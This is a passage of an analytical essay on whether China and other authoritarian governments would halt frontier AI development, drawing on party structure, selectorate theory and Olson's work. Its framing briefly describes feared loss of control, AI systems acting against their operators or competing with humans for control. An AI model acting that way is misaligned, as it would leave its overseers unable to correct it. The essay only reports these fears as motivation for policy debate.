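# Whether authoritarian governments could be moved to halt AI development by anything other than their own interests

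## The question, its terms and who decides

An authoritarian government is one that citizens cannot remove by voting. The Chinese Communist Party leads such a government in the country that comes closest to the United States in artificial intelligence (AI). Russia and the Gulf monarchies are also authoritarian, and they use AI, finance it or house the computers that run it. A growing number of researchers, company heads and politicians want the world to slow or stop the development of more capable systems. Many fear a loss of control, in which AI systems act against their operators' wishes and nobody can stop or correct them. It is unclear whether an authoritarian government would ever join a halt, and whether it would do so for any reason besides its leaders' interest in their own power and survival.

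In democracies, the case for slowing AI advances largely through public alarm. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from the American AI company Anthropic, warning that it and its rival OpenAI were racing to build something that could destroy humanity. Researchers had resigned over similar fears since 2023, as Noahpinion's *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion* points out, but this resignation reached national television. Barack Obama urged Democrats to attend to the risk, and Senator Bernie Sanders began drafting a ban on superintelligence, which is AI that greatly exceeds human ability in nearly all fields. According to CBS News' *U.S. and China must get over mutual distrust on AI development*, a group of Democratic lawmakers asked the Speaker of the House to delay a recess so that Congress could pass safeguards. He answered that hurried rules would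 cause the United States to lose the race to China. The pressure did not bring about a halt, but legislators had reason to respond to it because those who ignore frightened voters can lose their seats, a danger China's leaders do not face.

The Speaker's answer is part of a longer argument that Thompson (2026), in *How China Thinks About AI*, reports hearing repeatedly in the United States. According to this argument, America must slow down before it builds a machine that escapes human control, but it cannot slow down unless China does, and China will not, so America cannot. The argument depends on the claim that China will not slow down, and Thompson remarks that people who rely on this claim often also say they are not experts on China. The claim could also be true of only some kinds of halt, or true only until someone offers Beijing a reason to change its mind.

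### Ruling interests and other reasons

If a ruler's "own interests" include anything he wants, the answer is "no" by definition. Even a leader who gave up a weapon because he thought it wicked could be said to serve his own interest, because he wanted a clear conscience. Everything people do on purpose would count as self-interested in this sense, so the definition can't distinguish a ruler who would stop AI for his people's sake from one who would stop it only to keep his post. Joseph Butler, an English clergyman and philosopher, objected to this reasoning in his sermons of 1726. He argued that although every desire a person acts on is his own, it need not be about himself.

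The question is meaningful only if "interest" means something narrower than whatever a leader wants. A leadership's ruling interests are its members' stake in their office, safety and wealth, and in their party's continued rule. Other reasons are moral conviction, ideology, duty to the population, and standing abroad where leaders value it for itself. A leader who wants a good reputation abroad because it attracts investment that prevents unrest is pursuing a ruling interest. Ideology is harder to classify. A sincere communist may unselfishly want the party to stay in power because he believes its rule is good for China. His wish still counts as a ruling interest because its aim is the party's continued rule, and an outsider trying to change his mind about AI would have to appeal to that aim, just as with a cynic.

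Protecting national security can serve leaders' ruling interests or be a duty. Defeat in war or a long decline can bring down a government, and security is a ruling interest to the extent that leaders fear this. If a danger would kill many citizens but leave the leadership in place, leaders who gave something up to avert it would be acting from duty. Human extinction, the danger people most often cite in favour of a halt, would kill the leaders too. A government that halted AI development because it feared extinction would therefore be serving its ruling interests, even if it described the decision in nobler terms.

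Since leaders rarely describe their motives candidly, what they give up is better evidence than what they say. A leadership acted for reasons other than its own interests if it accepted a restriction that reduced its power or security and received no side payment (a benefit another state gives in return). The leaders must have foreseen the loss, because giving up a weapon they believed useless is no evidence of conscience. The test will miss leaders who act from duty when duty and interest favor the same choice.

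China's climate policy shows how hard the test is to pass. In *How China became climate-pilled*, Chan (2026) grants that China, the largest importer of oil and gas, took up clean energy partly to secure its supply. But he reasons that a government that cared only about supply would not try so hard to move away from coal, which China has in abundance, or to cut emissions from steel, aluminium and cement. Chan, who studies China at the Brookings Institution, concludes that its policymakers believe that climate change is real and serious and that China should act on it. He is right to look for conduct that an interest does not explain, but the only interest he rules out is energy supply. Smog angers city dwellers and clean technology earns money abroad, and both affect the party's hold on the country. The policy would pass the test only if it left the leadership worse off after counting such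 gains, and Chan's argument does not establish that.

### What would count as a halt

A halt means stopping the development of more capable AI systems, though existing systems can stay in use. Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought* describes a 2023 debate in which people who all thought AI was dangerous could not agree on what a "pause" was. They came closest to agreeing on a ban on frontier models, such as those trained with more compute than GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest system, with smaller models still permitted. That would count as a halt, even though much AI work would continue. Developers have since gone far past GPT-4, so a similar rule today would need a higher threshold or would have to order companies to withdraw products already on sale.

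A government can halt AI development unilaterally, whatever others do, or by agreement, on condition that its rivals stop too. An agreed halt needs verification, a way for each state to check that the others are complying. Connor Leahy of ControlAI, a nonprofit that works on extinction risk from AI, proposes an agreed halt. In the Los Angeles Times' *AI crisis heightens the stakes of Xi’s visit to Washington*, he calls for mutual monitoring to ensure that neither the United States nor China pursues recursive self-improvement, the use of AI systems to build better AI systems. Beijing's consent to such a deal would reveal little about its motives, because the American halt would itself make China's leaders safer. A government's motives would be much clearer if it halted unilaterally while believing that it was giving up an advantage.

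Two weaker measures are easy to confuse with a halt. One is a partial limit, which closes off one function or line of development and leaves the rest open. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, described such a limit in November 2026, when he said that Presidents Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions made with AI. (He said "SI", for superintelligence, the Trump administration's term for all AI.) Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reports his words alongside those of the Chinese state news agency, which mentioned only a general wish to keep AI under human control, so the limit may be looser than it sounds.

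Rules on use, the other weaker measure, govern how companies offer AI to the public. *China is scared of AI* (Chan, 2026) lists many such rules in China, including registration and a series of tests before most new public models can be released, labels on AI-generated content, and limits on how humanlike a chatbot may be. These rules address worries about deepfakes of political leaders, wrong statements about Taiwan or Tiananmen Square, and psychological dependence on chatbots. A company can obey all of them and still train a stronger model each year, so China's strictness about AI products is not a step towards stopping AI development.

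### Who decides in China

The Chinese Communist Party stands above the state, so the party would make any decision to halt AI. Its national congress meets every five years and elects the Central Committee. The Central Committee then elects the Politburo, the Politburo's Standing Committee and the general secretary from among its own members.

| Body | Size after the 2022 congress | Formal powers |
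|---|---|---|
| Central Committee | 205 full members, 171 alternates | Elects the bodies below and the general secretary; adopts major resolutions, usually at one plenum a year |
| Politburo | 24 | Exercises the Central Committee's powers between plenums |
| Standing Committee | 7 | Shares those powers and handles the most important business |

Xi Jinping has been general secretary since 2012. The general secretary comes from the Standing Committee and convenes its meetings and those of the Politburo, which gives him great influence over what they discuss. Xi also chairs the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces.

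On paper, authority flows upward from the larger bodies to the smaller ones. The October 2026 plenum gives an idea of how it flows in practice. According to the Global Times' *Communique of the Fifth Plenary Session of the 20th Central Committee* (2026), the Politburo presided, Xi reported on its behalf, and the Central Committee unanimously endorsed its work and adopted a resolution on party discipline that Xi had explained to it. ABC Color's *China eleva al Politburó al único militar que permanece junto a Xi* (2026) reports that the meeting also confirmed the expulsion of 33 senior figures from the party. Only 162 of the 205 full members attended. UA.News' *China promotes 10 Central Committee members, bypassing five*, which relays the *South China Morning Post*, reports that the plenum filled 10 of 24 vacant seats and, without giving reasons, passed over five alternates next in line under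 the party's charter.

The military has also lost most of its top seats. Purges have cut the Central Military Commission from seven members to two, Xi and General Zhang Shengmin. Mint's *Who is Zhang Shengmin?* notes that Zhang, whom the plenum raised to the Politburo, made his name investigating other officers for corruption and disloyalty. A Central Committee in this condition is unlikely to force a halt on Xi against his will, or to block one he wanted. An advocate of a halt would have to persuade few people, perhaps hardly anyone besides Xi.

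Below these bodies, party commissions prepare policy and coordinate the ministries. The Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission, which Xi chairs, works through the Cyberspace Administration of China, the regulator of online content and public AI services. The Central Science and Technology Commission, which the party created in 2023, directs research strategy and the drive for technological self-reliance. A halt would suit the first commission's concern with risk but conflict with the second's main purpose, so the leaders above both, not the regulator, would have to settle the matter. *local detours on a narrow path*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, observes that regulatory independence is not even an aspiration in China's system and that regulators come under pressure from central government, local government and companies.

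Once the top leaders decide, they can be severe with industry. The Diplomat reported in 2024 that regulators had stopped the stock-market listing of Jack Ma's financial company, Ant Group, and forced it to restructure. Lower-level officials are less certain to obey. According to ABC Color, Xi complained in a speech published by the party journal *Qiushi* in October 2026 that officials carry out some directives wrongly or not at all. An order to stop training advanced models would face the same problem, particularly in provinces that had courted AI companies.

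### Russia and the Gulf monarchies

China is a one-party regime, in which a party elite can in principle constrain the leader, although the events of 2026 raise doubts about how far China's elite still can. Russia is nearer to a personalist regime, in which one man rules and no institution can constrain him. Russia is well behind the United States and China in building advanced models, but it matters because it has a vast nuclear arsenal, has used AI in its war against Ukraine, and could use its UN Security Council veto to obstruct any halt that depended on the Council for enforcement.

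In the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, ruling families hold the power that the Communist Party holds in China. Both states have capital and cheap energy, and their state-backed companies, G42 in Abu Dhabi and Humain in Riyadh, are building large data centres around American chips. If the United States and China agreed to stop, developers who wanted to continue might try to move to the Gulf. The Gulf rulers' consent would therefore matter to a lasting halt, although their need for American chips gives the United States leverage over them that it lacks over Russia.

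### The two main positions

Observers of Beijing fall roughly into two camps. The first holds that the party's fear of losing control makes a halt negotiable. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* reports that a safety framework developed under the Cyberspace Administration has warned since 2024 that AI might one day compete with humans for control. Xi said in July 2026 that AI should always remain under human control, and in September his state security minister wrote that hostile use of AI could threaten the country's political security. Chan told the Los Angeles Times that China seems more and more willing to discuss an agreement as it appears to fall behind. The second camp holds that rivalry with Washington rules out a halt. In the same Los Angeles Times article, Daniel Remler of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think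 tank, accepts that the party would dislike an uncontrollable AI, but thinks it "a huge leap" to expect Beijing to negotiate over one, especially while it is behind. Mint's *China also thinks AI could kill us* (2026) likewise describes a government that acknowledges the danger but intends to catch up first. *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (Lee, 2026) notes that neither side promised to slow down in the US-China talks of 2026.

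The record so far favors the second camp, but part of it is weaker evidence than it looks. Beijing's foreign ministry and state media rejected the slowdown that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in September 2026. But his plan also urged tighter curbs on Chinese model makers to preserve the American lead, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese state media dismisses ‘self-serving’ AI slowdown call*. A government could reject that plan and still accept a halt that bound both countries equally, and nobody has yet offered Beijing one. Both camps also argue entirely from the rulers' interests. They disagree about whether China's leaders have more to fear from AI or from the United States, and neither camp expects those leaders to give anything up for the sake of humanity.

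## What keeps authoritarian leaders in office, and how a halt would affect it

Authoritarian leaders who lose office usually lose it to people who work for them, and rarely to voters. The political scientist Milan Svolik counted 303 authoritarian leaders who lost power by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008. Insiders such as generals, ministers and party colleagues removed 205 of them, about two-thirds, while popular uprisings removed 32. The count excludes leaders who died in office or retired under their party's rules, so it shows who removes leaders but not how often they fall. Xi Jinping also seems to have concluded from Soviet history that the main threat comes from insiders. *China in Xi’s “New Era”* (Shirk, 2018) reports that the Chinese Communist Party requires all its members to watch a documentary in which the Soviet public stays loyal to communism while leaders such as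 Gorbachev and Yeltsin destroy it.

A halt to AI development would affect a leader's hold on office mainly through the people around him. It could deprive them of money and promotion, or protect them from a danger they share with him.

### Selectorate theory

The best-known account of how leaders keep their supporters is selectorate theory, which Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, Alastair Smith, Randolph Siverson and James Morrow developed and set out at length in *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003). They compare governments by the size of two groups. The selectorate (S) is everyone with a formal say in choosing the leader. The winning coalition (W) is the part of the selectorate whose support the leader needs to stay in office. In a mass democracy, the selectorate is the electorate, and the winning coalition is a large part of it. In an autocracy, the winning coalition is often a handful of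 powerful people, though the selectorate may be huge, as in a communist party with millions of members who could in principle rise to the top.

*Political Institutions, Policy Choice and the Survival of Leaders* (Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues, 2002) models politics as a contest that repeats indefinitely. In each round the leader has a budget, R, to spend on public and private goods. Public goods, such as national security and the rule of law, benefit everyone in the country. Private goods, such as monopolies, jobs and chances to take bribes, go to supporters he chooses. If he provides x units of public goods at a price of p each and gives each of W supporters private goods worth g, he spends px + Wg and keeps the rest. A challenger then makes a rival offer from the same budget. The leader loses office only if fewer than W of his supporters stay with him and the challenger has at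 least W backers.

Private goods cost more with each supporter a leader has to reward, while a public good costs the same however many people benefit. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues illustrate this with a leader who has $1,000, enough to buy a public good worth $20 to each person in the country. If he needs only ten supporters, he can give each of them $100 instead, and they will prefer the money. If he needs 100, he can give each only $10, and they will prefer the public good. The two options are worth the same to supporters when he needs 50. A leader with a small coalition therefore favors private goods, even if he has nothing against the public, because they are the cheapest way to keep the supporters he needs.

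A supporter who deserts to a challenger risks being left out of the new coalition, because the challenger, once in power, may replace the people who put him there with others he likes better. In the model he chooses from the whole selectorate, so a deserter's chance of a place is the ratio W/S. When that chance is small, supporters stay loyal even to a leader who pays them little.

A simplified calculation that ignores public goods shows how strong this loyalty effect can be. Suppose that supporters value each year's income at 90% of the previous year's, and that a challenger who needs ten backers can offer each of them $100 in his first year. If the selectorate has 20 members, a deserter has a 50% chance of keeping his place among the challenger's backers after that year, and the leader can hold his ten supporters by paying each about $18 a year. If the selectorate has 1,000 members, the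 deserter's chance falls to 1%, and the leader can pay each supporter about $10 a year and keep nearly $900 of his $1,000.

Protection from an AI catastrophe is a public good, but a small coalition gives a leader no reason to neglect a danger that would kill his supporters along with everyone else. In the $1,000 example, the ten supporters refuse the public good because it is worth only $20 to each of them. They would choose it over $100 in cash if it were worth $150 to each, and a measure that saved their lives would be worth far more than that. A small coalition does give a leader reason to neglect harms that are modest for each person and spread across the population, such as lower wages.

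The loyalty effect also gives some rulers room to act for reasons other than their own interests. In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, a leader who can keep his supporters cheaply has a large surplus to spend as he likes. He could put it in a foreign bank or spend it on a cause. If a halt left his supporters worse off, he could compensate them and still keep his office. A leader who has to spend his whole budget on staying in office couldn't do this, even if he thought a halt was right.

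### How well the evidence supports the theory

The 2003 book reported that larger winning coalitions went with faster growth, more civil liberties and better public health. Clarke and Stone (2008), in *Democracy and the Logic of Political Survival*, reran its main tests and found a statistical error. Democracies have large coalitions, so measures of democracy and coalition size are highly correlated (0.8), and a test has to separate their effects. The book's tests replaced each country's democracy score with the part of the score that coalition size could not predict. This credited everything the two measures had in common to coalition size, exactly as if the tests had left democracy out.

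When Clarke and Stone put the original scores back, 33 of 70 results lost statistical significance or became significant in the opposite direction. The faulty method had exaggerated the effect of coalition size in 64 of the 70. For instance, the book estimated that people under the largest coalitions lived nearly 13.5 years longer than people under the smallest, which was more than four times too high.

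Morrow, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues (2008), in *Retesting Selectorate Theory*, accepted the criticism of their method but not the conclusion drawn from it. They ran new tests without the faulty step and reported that coalition size had the predicted, statistically significant effect on 28 of 31 public and private goods. This restores much of the theory's empirical support, but the data remain crude. The book's measure of coalition size (W) can take only five values and its measure of selectorate size (S) only three, which gives little basis for distinguishing one autocracy from another.

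To assess a halt, we need to tell autocracies apart, and the theory has more serious trouble doing this. Gallagher and Hanson (2013) point out in *Authoritarian Survival, Resilience, and the Selectorate Theory* that China, Vietnam and North Korea have the same W and S in the data for nearly the whole period covered. According to the theory, all three should therefore have looked like North Korea, with a narrow elite living well and little improvement for anyone else. China and Vietnam instead combined repression with fast growth and large reductions in poverty.

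Gallagher and Hanson attribute the failure partly to how the 2003 model treats people outside the selectorate, who can work less if taxes rise but can never revolt. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith later added revolution, but their revised model still bundles schools and roads with free speech and free assembly, so a ruler cannot provide schools and roads while withholding those freedoms. Chinese governments have done this for decades, because growth makes revolt less attractive and repression makes it harder to organize.

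The other problem with selectorate theory is that it assumes everyone in the selectorate wants the same things, so only the coalition's size can matter, not its membership. Gallagher and Hanson argue that China's reforms after 1978 show that membership does matter. Deng Xiaoping kept the top bodies roughly the same size but changed who sat in them, giving more weight to provincial leaders who gained from markets and foreign investment. The party also began to judge local officials by growth and investment. Their careers came to depend on reform, and they defended it against central planners in Beijing.

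*Power Tool or Dull Blade?* (2015), a later article by the same two scholars, adds that W and S may mean little where formal rules for choosing leaders are absent or have no effect. In China, for example, if the selectorate is the party's membership of about 100 million, W/S is practically zero and Xi's supporters should be almost unconditionally loyal. If it is the 205 full members of the Central Committee, and a leader needs a majority of 103, W/S is about one half and deserting him should be much less risky. The theory doesn't settle which group is the selectorate, so it supports opposite conclusions about how secure Xi is.

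These criticisms leave intact the basic point that a leader must satisfy certain people and can neglect others. Predicting how he would treat a proposal to halt AI requires knowing whom he must satisfy and what they stand to lose. A coalition of security chiefs worried about uncontrollable AI could favor a halt, while a coalition of the same size made up of provincial leaders who rely on AI companies for growth could resist it.

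### Central committees as a check on the leader

Shirk has studied this relationship in China since the 1990s and calls it reciprocal accountability, because each side owes its position to the other. The top leaders appoint officials to run provinces, ministries and military units. Many of those officials sit on the Central Committee, which elects the top leaders under the party's constitution. Shirk compares them to the pope and the cardinals, with one important difference: the top leaders can remove Central Committee members, while cardinals keep their vote until they are 80.

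The best-known case of a central committee using its power comes from the Soviet Union. In June 1957 Nikita Khrushchev's opponents had a majority in the Presidium, as the Politburo was then called, and tried to remove him as party leader. He refused to go, insisting that only the Central Committee could dismiss him. Marshal Zhukov, the defence minister, provided aircraft to bring its members to Moscow, where they backed Khrushchev and threw out his leading opponents. Many of the members were provincial party secretaries who owed Khrushchev their posts. He had also just increased their power by moving much of the management of industry from ministries in Moscow to the regions.

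Seven years later Khrushchev no longer had their support. In 1962 he had split most provincial party organizations into an industrial half and an agricultural half, which left many secretaries running only part of their old territory. Before moving against him in October 1964, Leonid Brezhnev and others sounded out Central Committee members. The Presidium then pressed Khrushchev to resign, and this time the Central Committee approved. National policy was in dispute in both 1957 and 1964, but the careers of the people voting were also at stake. A leader who ordered an unpopular halt could expect the same mix of motives in any committee that could still remove him.

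It is doubtful that China's Central Committee can still constrain its leader. In 2007 and 2012 its members at least took part in straw polls on who should join the leadership, and Shirk reports a common belief that Xi became heir apparent because he beat Li Keqiang in the 2007 poll. Before the 2017 congress Xi replaced the polls with interviews, 57 of which he conducted himself. During his first term the party's discipline commission punished 17 full and 17 alternate members of the Central Committee, and Xi accused six powerful figures of plotting to seize power. The committee had few means of resisting, because it met only seven times in five years and no written rule set a term limit or retirement age for the general secretary.

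In 2018, Shirk thought that resistance to Xi might build during his second term, as politicians lost their patronage and their chances of promotion. If it did, it did not stop him from taking a third term in 2022, and the depleted Central Committee that met in October 2026 did not oppose him. The purges can be read as a sign that Xi still fears his colleagues, since he would otherwise have less reason to keep removing them. But if so, he fears a conspiracy, and a secret agreement among conspirators is much harder to reach than a majority in a vote.

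Provincial officials make up about 45% of the Central Committee by Shirk's figures, compared with 25% for central government, 18% for the party apparatus and 10% for the military. She uses this share to explain why Beijing often struggles to carry out policies that hurt provincial economies. Provincial leaders probably could not vote down a halt, but they could enforce it slowly.

### One-party and personalist regimes

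How dangerously an authoritarian government behaves depends partly on whether an elite can constrain its leader. The political scientist Jessica Weeks sorted authoritarian regimes by whether a domestic elite could punish the leader and whether civilians or soldiers held power. She compared how often they started military conflicts in the second half of the twentieth century. Civilian regimes with a constrained leader, such as the Soviet Union after Stalin, started conflicts about as rarely as democracies did. Personalist regimes and military juntas started more.

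Weeks argues that officials in a constrained civilian regime lose something when a war goes badly and can punish the leader for it. A personalist ruler has surrounded himself with people who depend on him, so he is more likely to keep his post after a defeat. He may also be more ambitious and readier to use force, because such men are more likely to fight their way to unchecked power. These two explanations are hard to separate in the data, but they have different implications for China, because Xi rose through an orderly party career and became personally dominant afterwards.

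Nuclear weapons are a closer parallel to AI, because in both cases a government has to decide whether to develop a dangerous technology that could also protect it. Christopher Way and Jessica Weeks found in 2014 that governments under personalist rulers were substantially more likely than others to pursue nuclear weapons. They argue that such rulers have a strong motive, because a bomb deters foreign powers that might overthrow them, and that few of their colleagues are in a position to object. Saddam Hussein in Iraq and Muammar Gaddafi in Libya both fit this description. However, few states have pursued nuclear weapons, so the result depends heavily on a handful of cases. Some democracies have also built them, including Britain, France and India.

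If these findings carry over to AI, Xi's accumulation of power makes China less likely to hold back. That inference calls for caution for two reasons. In Weeks's account, fear of punishment after a failed war restrains the leader, but nobody would be left to punish him after human extinction. Colleagues could restrain him only beforehand, by persuading him or refusing to go along. The inference also assumes that the colleagues are more cautious than the leader. If they profit from AI and he fears it, they could use their power to block a halt. A personalist ruler who became convinced of the danger could order a halt without first winning majority support, though his successor could cancel it just as easily.

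### When a ruler shares his society's fate

The economist Mancur Olson gave a reason why even a thoroughly selfish ruler may protect the people he rules. In a 1993 article he discussed Feng Yuxiang, a Chinese warlord of the 1920s who taxed his subjects heavily but suppressed the roving bandits who preyed on them. Most of his subjects seemed to prefer him to the bandits. Olson argued that a roving bandit takes everything he can carry, because the next bandit will take whatever he leaves. A bandit who settles down and keeps other thieves out does better by taking only a share each year, leaving people enough to make work worthwhile. He also pays for order and roads because they increase what he can collect later. Olson called this stake in the territory's prosperity an "encompassing interest".

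Olson and Martin McGuire later showed the extent of such an interest. A ruler who takes a third of national income in taxes also receives a third of any increase in it. He will therefore spend on public goods until the last dollar adds only three dollars to national income, whereas a ruler who counted everyone's gains as his own would continue until it added only one. The ruler who takes a third also bears a third of any fall in national income, so he would accept a gamble that cost his society nearly three times what he expected to gain from it.

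Olson's argument depends on the ruler expecting to stay in power. A ruler who may fall next month has little use for next year's taxes, so his best policy is close to that of a roving bandit, who takes what he can and leaves. A secure ruler has more to lose from his country's ruin, which suggests that a weaker Xi would not necessarily help outsiders who want a halt. But secure rulers can still judge badly. Mao was dominant when he launched the Great Leap Forward in 1958, and the famine that followed killed tens of millions of people. Olson also assumed that a ruler's income comes from his subjects' work, and AI that could replace workers would make rulers less dependent on that work.

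Olson's ruler cares about a harm in proportion to the share of it that falls on him, and that share differs greatly among the dangers of AI. Human extinction would affect him fully. So would a loss of control in which AI systems took over the functions of government, because he would lose his office even if he survived. Loyal colleagues and police could not protect him from either.

Mass unemployment would affect an authoritarian leader only by lowering revenue or causing unrest, and China's leaders have already survived a severe episode of it. Between 1997 and 2001, as Gallagher and Hanson recount, state-owned enterprises laid off more than 30 million people, many of whom had expected a job for life. Observers predicted upheaval, but only a handful of the strikes and demonstrations that followed brought together workers from different workplaces, and none spread between regions. The authorities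 often paid strikers the wages and pensions they were owed, arrested the organizers, and expanded unemployment insurance and income support. AI could put more people out of work, and more quickly, so the same methods might fail. Still, a leadership with this experience is likely to see job losses as something to manage with money and police rather than a reason to stop developing AI.

Some disasters, such as an epidemic started with the help of AI, fall between these extremes because they would kill many people but leave the state standing. A ruler with good doctors and a guarded residence would be at less risk than his subjects. His own interests would lead him to prevent such a disaster only to the extent that it threatened the economy, the army or public order.

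### A worked illustration

The following calculation combines these considerations, using invented numbers to illustrate the reasoning, not to estimate any real leader's chances. Suppose a leader cares only about himself. He values being in office at the end of some period at 1, being alive but out of office at L, and an AI catastrophe at 0. He keeps office with probability s0 if he halts AI development, and with probability s1 if development continues and no catastrophe occurs.

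A halt is then worth s0 + (1 − s0)L to him. Continuing is worth s1 + (1 − s1)L, multiplied by the probability that no catastrophe happens. The two are equal when the risk of catastrophe is

1 − [s0 + (1 − s0)L] / [s1 + (1 − s1)L].

This is the highest risk he will tolerate. If he believes the true risk is greater, he prefers to halt.

| Leader | L | s0 | s1 | Value of a halt | Value of continuing if no catastrophe occurs | Highest tolerable risk |
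|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elected leader | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.850 | 0.880 | 3.4% |
| Insecure autocrat | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.820 | 0.910 | 9.9% |
| Secure autocrat | 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.955 | 0.973 | 1.8% |

The elected leader and the insecure autocrat both gain 10 percentage points of security from AI, but the autocrat tolerates almost three times the risk because losing office would be much worse for him. An elected politician who loses can run again, while a fallen autocrat may go to prison. Losing office would be equally bad for both autocrats, but AI improves the secure one's chances of staying by only 2 points, so he has little reason to risk his life. The tolerable risk equals (s1 − s0)(1 − L) divided by the value of continuing, so it rises with the security that AI adds (s1 − s0) and with how much worse life would be out of office (1 − L).

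The secure autocrat in this example is more cautious than the elected leader, which agrees with Olson, but this result depends on the numbers chosen. Holcombe notes in a review of *The Logic of Political Survival* that autocrats stay in office roughly twice as long as democratic leaders. If an elected leader has an even chance of staying in office through the period, and the risk of losing office is constant over time, an autocrat with twice the expected tenure has a chance of about 0.7. Even the "insecure" autocrat in the table is safer than that. With s0 at 0.7 and s1 at 0.8, the tolerable risk rises to 11%.

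Life after office also varies among autocrats. Jiang Zemin and Hu Jintao retired peacefully, but Zhao Ziyang, whom Deng removed as general secretary during the Tiananmen crisis of 1989, spent the rest of his life under house arrest. Shirk argues that Xi has made too many enemies to leave willingly, which would put his L near the bottom of the scale. If the insecure autocrat could count on a retirement as comfortable as the elected leader's, with L at 0.7, the risk he tolerates would fall from 9.9% to 3.1%. It is hard to see who could promise him that, since his successors would control the courts and police and could change their minds.

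The calculation takes s0 and s1 as given, although most of the disagreement is about them. If AI endangered the leader's position, s1 would be lower than s0 and he would prefer a halt even with no risk of catastrophe. If a rival state kept developing AI after he stopped, s0 would fall and he would tolerate more risk. His choice also depends on his own estimate of the probability of catastrophe, which may be far from the true probability.

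Timing also matters. Xi is 73, so if AI strengthens his government within five years and the danger arrives in twenty, he may benefit from the gains without ever facing the danger. A party that expects to rule for generations should take the later danger more seriously, and a collective leadership with younger members might do so on its behalf. This is perhaps the strongest reason to think a well-functioning one-party regime would be more open to a halt than an ageing personalist ruler.

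Above all, the leader in the example cares about no one else. Suppose he counted a catastrophe as −1 instead of 0, so that other people's deaths mattered to him as much as the difference between dying himself and staying in office. The insecure autocrat would then tolerate a risk of 4.7%, down from 9.9%, and the secure one 0.9%, down from 1.8%. Even this much concern would change an autocrat's decision only if the risk he perceived lay between his old and new limits. Below that range he would continue despite his concern for others, and above it self-interest alone would make him stop.

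## What AI development gives an authoritarian government

China's leaders expect AI to raise economic growth, help the police control the population and strengthen the armed forces, all of which would make their rule more secure. AI could also make them less dependent on the officials and soldiers who keep them in power. If development halted, they would lose only the part of each benefit that requires AI more capable than today's.

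### Economic growth

The Chinese Communist Party cannot justify its rule by elections, so it relies heavily on rising living standards. Growth also pays for the police, for pensions, and for the contracts and posts that keep supporters loyal. When growth has faltered, the leadership has been willing to give up some control over AI. In April 2023 the Cyberspace Administration proposed that developers guarantee that everything their chatbots learned from and produced was true and accurate, which no developer could do. The economy had grown by only 3.1% in 2022, youth unemployment was about to reach 21.3%, and ChatGPT had shown that Chinese companies were behind. Scholars and companies objected, and the final rules in July were much milder.

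Singer and Sheehan (2025), in *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads*, see a cycle in which the Chinese Communist Party tightens its control of AI companies when it feels technologically strong and the economy is doing well, and loosens it when China is behind and growth is weak. The cycle has turned only a few times since 2017, which is little evidence for a general rule, but it suggests a halt would be hardest to obtain during a slump.

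China's main policy for turning AI into growth is AI Plus, a drive to bring AI into factories, hospitals, public services and most other parts of the economy. In July 2025 Singer and Sheehan described it as a rallying cry that helped officials raise money but lacked a plan or a division of duties among ministries. The following month the State Council, China's cabinet, set a target "penetration rate" for AI devices and agents (programs that carry out tasks for their users) of 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030, without making clear how officials should measure it.

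AI Plus is also part of the 15th Five-Year Plan, which sets national priorities for 2026 to 2030. In its recommendations for the plan, the Central Committee called for the full implementation of AI Plus and for "extraordinary measures" to achieve breakthroughs in areas such as chips and basic software. The government's March 2026 work report added plans for new computing clusters on a very large scale, according to Xinhua's *China's core AI industry scale tops 1.2 trln yuan in 2025* (2026).

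The same article gives the official value of China's core AI industry in 2025 as more than 1.2 trillion yuan, or about $174 billion. China Daily (2026) reports a government research institute's estimate that the industry grew by 40% that year. The industry's value is less than 1% of China's annual output of about 140 trillion yuan, and its actual share is probably smaller because industry totals of this kind usually count sales instead of value added. To raise national growth much, AI will have to make other industries more productive.

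There is little evidence that it is doing so. In March 2026 the industry minister said that more than 30% of larger manufacturers had adopted AI by the end of 2025. Xinhua's *China's core AI industry tops 1.2 trillion yuan* (2026) reports that in December another official from his ministry again put the share at more than 30%, and put the core AI industry's size at more than 1.2 trillion yuan. Either adoption slowed sharply in 2026 or officials were repeating old figures. There is clearer evidence of demand for the equipment. WAM's *China's digital industry revenue rises 14.8%* (2026) reports that the digital industry's profits rose by 23.4% in the first three quarters of the year, partly because of demand for AI.

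AI also gives local leaders something to compete over. Liaoning, a northeastern province known for heavy industry, aims to have an AI industry worth 100 billion yuan by 2027. When venture capital for Chinese AI startups fell by nearly half in early 2025, state-owned companies and local governments took the lead in new projects, despite heavy debts. Singer and Sheehan attribute the rush partly to officials' wish to attract investment and look competent to their superiors. A project can therefore advance an official's career even if it does little for the economy, and the party draws much of its Central Committee from local officials like these.

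### An ageing population

China's population has fallen every year since 2022. Fewer than 8 million babies were born in 2025, less than half the number in 2016. With fewer workers and more pensioners, the government has to raise contributions, cut pensions or make people work longer, all of which are unpopular. In 2025 it began raising the retirement age for the first time since the 1950s. If AI and robots allowed each worker to produce more, the government could support more pensioners while relying less on these measures.

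Research by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo gives this argument some support. They found that countries whose workforces were ageing faster had adopted more industrial robots, and that ageing countries had not grown more slowly per person since 1990. China already installs more than half of the world's new industrial robots each year. But these findings concern machines that do factory work, where young workers are becoming scarce. Today's language models are best at office work, which is what China's unemployed graduates are looking for. The models cannot wash or lift an elderly patient, though humanoid robots might eventually do so. Chinese companies have developed more than 400 models of humanoid robot, but that number is weak evidence of how useful the robots are.

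Automation also creates a problem for pension finance because machines pay no contributions, so the state would have to collect more from the companies that own them. It has the power to do this but might hesitate if it is trying to attract AI investment. AI could still ease the burden of an ageing population, and the leadership would find this benefit hard to replace because decades of low births have already determined how many workers China will have in the 2040s.

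### Control of the population

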